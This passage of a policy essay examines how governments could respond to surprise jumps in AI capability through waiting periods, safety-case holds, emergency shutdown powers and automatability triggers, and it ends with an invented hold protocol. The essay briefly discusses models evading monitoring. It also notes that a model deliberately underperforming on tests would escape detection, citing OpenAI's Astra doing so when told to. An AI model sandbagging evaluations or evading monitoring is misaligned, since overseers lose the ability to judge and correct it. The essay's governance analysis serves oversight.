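Kaplan would also track models' ability after all their training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Models' ability to evade monitoring seems the best basis for OpenAI's first limit, because Altman and Brockman want that limit to depend on whether people can still monitor models. Testers can also measure this directly instead of inferring it from how well a model predicts text.

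### A waiting period for every new model

Dario Amodei's outline for US legislation proposes a rule that requires no forecast and very little measurement. A developer that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. The rule would apply whatever the model was good at, including things nobody had tested.

Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Its staff may still use the model for safety and security work during the wait. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. But Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments,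 according to Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). Anthropic could therefore drop the wait if it became inconvenient.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of a waiting period. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei (2026) had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down so that safety work could catch up, and hoped to gain a year or two. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, even a one-year delay would require a wait of almost six months.

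Critics find the plan far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that AI reaches a critical level of ability six model generations after recursive self-improvement begins, in which case six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. That is much longer than the US lead over China, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

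These criticisms concern the total delay before superintelligence. An institution responding to one surprising model may care more about having time to examine it, and a wait can provide that time even if it hardly delays superintelligence. Two weeks is still short for an examination. METR needed 11 weeks at Anthropic to estimate the company's pace of research, which would just about fit into a 90-day wait.

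The rule also depends on what counts as "significantly more capable". A developer could avoid the wait by training five models in a row, each only slightly better than the one before. Drafters can prevent this by requiring that each model be compared with the last one that completed a wait.

### Holding a model until its developer shows it is safe

Amodei's outline goes further by blocking the training or deployment of models whose safety and security have not improved along with their abilities. Altman and Brockman's second principle is similar. Both require the developer to show that a model is safe enough, whereas most laws require a regulator to show that it is dangerous. US law already places this burden on the developers of new medicines and airliners. The rule holds back a model with an unfamiliar ability unless its developer can make a convincing case for releasing it.

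Developers can present evidence only about dangers that somebody has thought of, as with Boeing's tests of the 787's battery. A more reliable argument for safety is that a model could do little damage whatever its abilities, because it runs on an isolated network or only a few supervised users can use it. This favours gradual release, in which each larger group gets the model only after the previous group has used it for a while without serious trouble.

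The main argument against such holds is their cost. Suppose a new model is worth $1 billion a month to its users, a dangerous one would do $100 billion of damage, and a three-month hold would catch half of the dangerous ones. The hold costs $3 billion, so it is worthwhile only if more than 6% of new models are dangerous. A two-week hold costs about $0.5 billion, so even one that caught only a quarter of the dangerous models would be worthwhile if more than about 2% of new models were dangerous. A short hold on every model is therefore much easier to defend than a long one, though a longer hold makes sense for a model that has already set off an alarm.

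Some of the harms a hold can cause are hard to express in money. Amodei, who supports slowing down, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A hold can also leave people more exposed to attack if it keeps a model that finds software flaws away from those who repair them. Giving these defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, reduces this risk. Mehta adds that small developers may not be able to afford heavy compliance work, and that strict rules can drive research underground.

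A hold can also delay customers' access to a model without protecting the public for long. If a foreign developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model a month later, the cautious company's customers will have lost a month of use and the public will have gained at most a month of protection. That month is nearly worthless unless somebody uses it to prepare defences.

### Emergency powers

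A government can also hold powers in reserve for emergencies, such as the shutdown powers that the California governor's office has recommended. In Amodei's outline for federal law, government testers or licensed private ones could block a company from training a model as well as from releasing it. Such powers don't require the law to name an ability in advance, because an official decides at the time whether to use them. But the law still has to specify who can declare an emergency, on what evidence and for how long.

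The safest design would separate assessment from decision, as in the programmes that McCray and colleagues studied. A technical agency would certify that the evidence meets the legal standard, and a separate official would decide whether to act. An official also has to be on duty at all times, with a named deputy, because an emergency may begin outside working hours.

The standard of evidence should rise with the length of the order. An order lasting a few days could require only that experts cannot rule out severe harm. A two-month extension could require them to find such harm more likely than not, and the government would publish as much of the evidence as it safely could. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* suggests that patterns of incidents and signs of misuse should also be able to trigger restrictions. These triggers are useful here because people may see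 the harm done by an unfamiliar ability before they understand the ability.

The default matters as much for ending an emergency as for starting one. Under the US National Emergencies Act, the president can renew an emergency every year, and Congress needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority to end it. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed both resolutions and the emergency continued. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament does not approve them. The British default is much better for a power to shut down AI systems.

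Mehta treats the state as a possible danger, which few proposals for AI governance do. Officials could use safety powers to monitor what labs can do, force them to help intelligence agencies, demand secret access to models or punish companies that had fallen out of political favour. Mehta's remedies include strict limits on how officials may use the data they collect, an oversight board with members from labs and civil society, court review, and expiry dates. Applying every order to all models with comparable test results would also make it harder for an official to single out one company.

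A shutdown order is also useless if nobody can carry it out safely. By the time a government wants to shut down a model, hospitals and power companies may depend on it. Mehta borrows the idea of a "living will" from banks, which plan how they could close without bringing down others. AI developers would plan how to interrupt or retire a model, which would reveal who depended on it. Officials could then cut off the riskiest uses first and leave the rest running.

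### Laws that wait for cheap compliance

Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier, who study law and AI, suggest that a legislature pass a law now that takes effect only when AI can do the compliance work cheaply enough. This condition, which they call an automatability trigger, depends on the cost of compliance, not on danger. For instance, if a safety report takes 1,000 hours of staff time at $100 an hour, it costs $100,000. The law could take effect once an approved AI system can produce an equally good report for $5,000.

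This suits sudden jumps because a large rise in general ability tends to make AI both more dangerous and better at paperwork. The law would therefore take effect at about the right time, even if it named no specific danger. It might also win votes from legislators who object mainly to the burden on small companies.

However, how dangerous a model is relates only loosely to how well it does compliance paperwork. A model could become very good at hacking while still writing unreliable safety reports, and the law would not take effect. Somebody also has to certify that the automated reports are good enough, and companies that would rather not comply have little reason to help. An automatability trigger should therefore have a backstop date, as the EU's first plan for delaying its high-risk rules did.

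Automation also doesn't reduce the cost of the most expensive safeguards. A three-month hold costs a developer three months of sales even if an AI system fills in all the forms. O'Keefe and Frazier's idea therefore works much better for duties to document and report than for holds.

### A worked protocol

The following invented protocol combines several of these ideas. A surprise trigger starts a short hold, so officials have to make a judgement only after the model is on hold.

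| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Detection | An independent laboratory runs eight broad tests on every frontier model before wide use inside the company. An alarm follows if two scores beat their published ranges, or if two testers report a seriously harmful ability that no existing rule covers. |
| Automatic hold | For 14 days the developer may not release the model, connect it to outside systems or use it for AI research. Safety testing and security work continue. |
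| Decision-maker | By day 14 the director of a national AI agency must end the hold, end it with conditions, or extend it by 60 days with published reasons. A named deputy takes over if the director is unavailable. |
| If nobody decides | The hold continues, but the developer can ask a court to lift it. |
| Expiry | The hold ends on day 74 unless the legislature votes to continue it. |
| Rehearsal | Twice a year, without warning, the laboratory sends the agency and one developer an invented result. Observers time how long each step takes. |

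The automatic part causes little delay. If a developer finishes four models a year and each has a 5.7% chance of a false alarm, it loses an average of about three days a year to false 14-day holds. It would lose 19 days if any one surprising score could set off an alarm. With the correlated tests described earlier, it would lose about five days under the two-score rule. These figures assume that the director lifts every false hold on time, and they exclude alarms that testers raise themselves.

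An extension also burdens the director, who must defend it before a legislative committee within a month. As with an escape clause, this requirement should discourage extensions made only out of caution without making them impossible.

Suppose a new model can tell who wrote almost any anonymous text from a few paragraphs. This would endanger whistleblowers and dissidents, but no rule mentions this ability. The model is also better than expected in general, and it scores above the range on two of the eight tests. The hold starts that day. On day 5 a tester notices that the model has correctly named the writer of an unsigned review. By day 11 the laboratory has tried 200 anonymous texts, and the model has identified who wrote 160 of them. On day 13 the director extends the hold. The developer trains the model to refuse such requests and adds software to catch attempts to get around the refusals,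 and newspapers get time to change how they handle letters from confidential sources. On day 60 the director allows the release, provided the developer keeps these safeguards in place.

Nobody had to predict this ability, but the result depended partly on luck. If the model had improved only at identifying authors, all eight scores could have stayed within their ranges. The protocol would then have relied on two testers noticing the ability and being willing to report it. A model that deliberately underperformed on the tests would also have triggered no alarm, and OpenAI's Astra could do that undetected when told to.

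The testers might also have found nothing in time. Suppose they can examine 300 varied tasks in 14 days, and the ability shows up in one task in 500. They have only a 45% chance of seeing it even once before the director has to decide. With 60 days at the same rate, the chance rises to 92%. A director who sees surprising scores but no identifiable danger will be under strong pressure to end the hold, and the developer will correctly point out that most alarms are false. The law could let the director extend the hold once based on the scores alone, though false alarms would then take up much more than three days a year.

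A developer could weaken the protocol by using a half-trained model for research before declaring it finished, since the tests come only at the end. Drafters could also require tests at set points during training. More tests would produce more false alarms, so the panel would have to widen the ranges to keep the overall rate the same.

Rehearsals would expose failures that slow the response, such as a deputy who did not know about the job or engineers who needed four days to disconnect the model. Mehta proposes measuring how long people take to assess a report, how many of them apply the planned measures and how long an intruder goes undetected. But an exercise with an invented result cannot show whether the director would resist a real developer with a finished product and a competitor close behind.

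The expiry date is the hardest choice. If engineers can't make the model safe by day 74 and the legislature is deadlocked, the developer may release it anyway. Without an expiry date, a single official could keep a harmless model off the market indefinitely. Drafters who worry more about an unsafe release could let a court extend the hold by 30 days at a time if the agency proves that severe harm is likely, which the director did not have to prove at the start.
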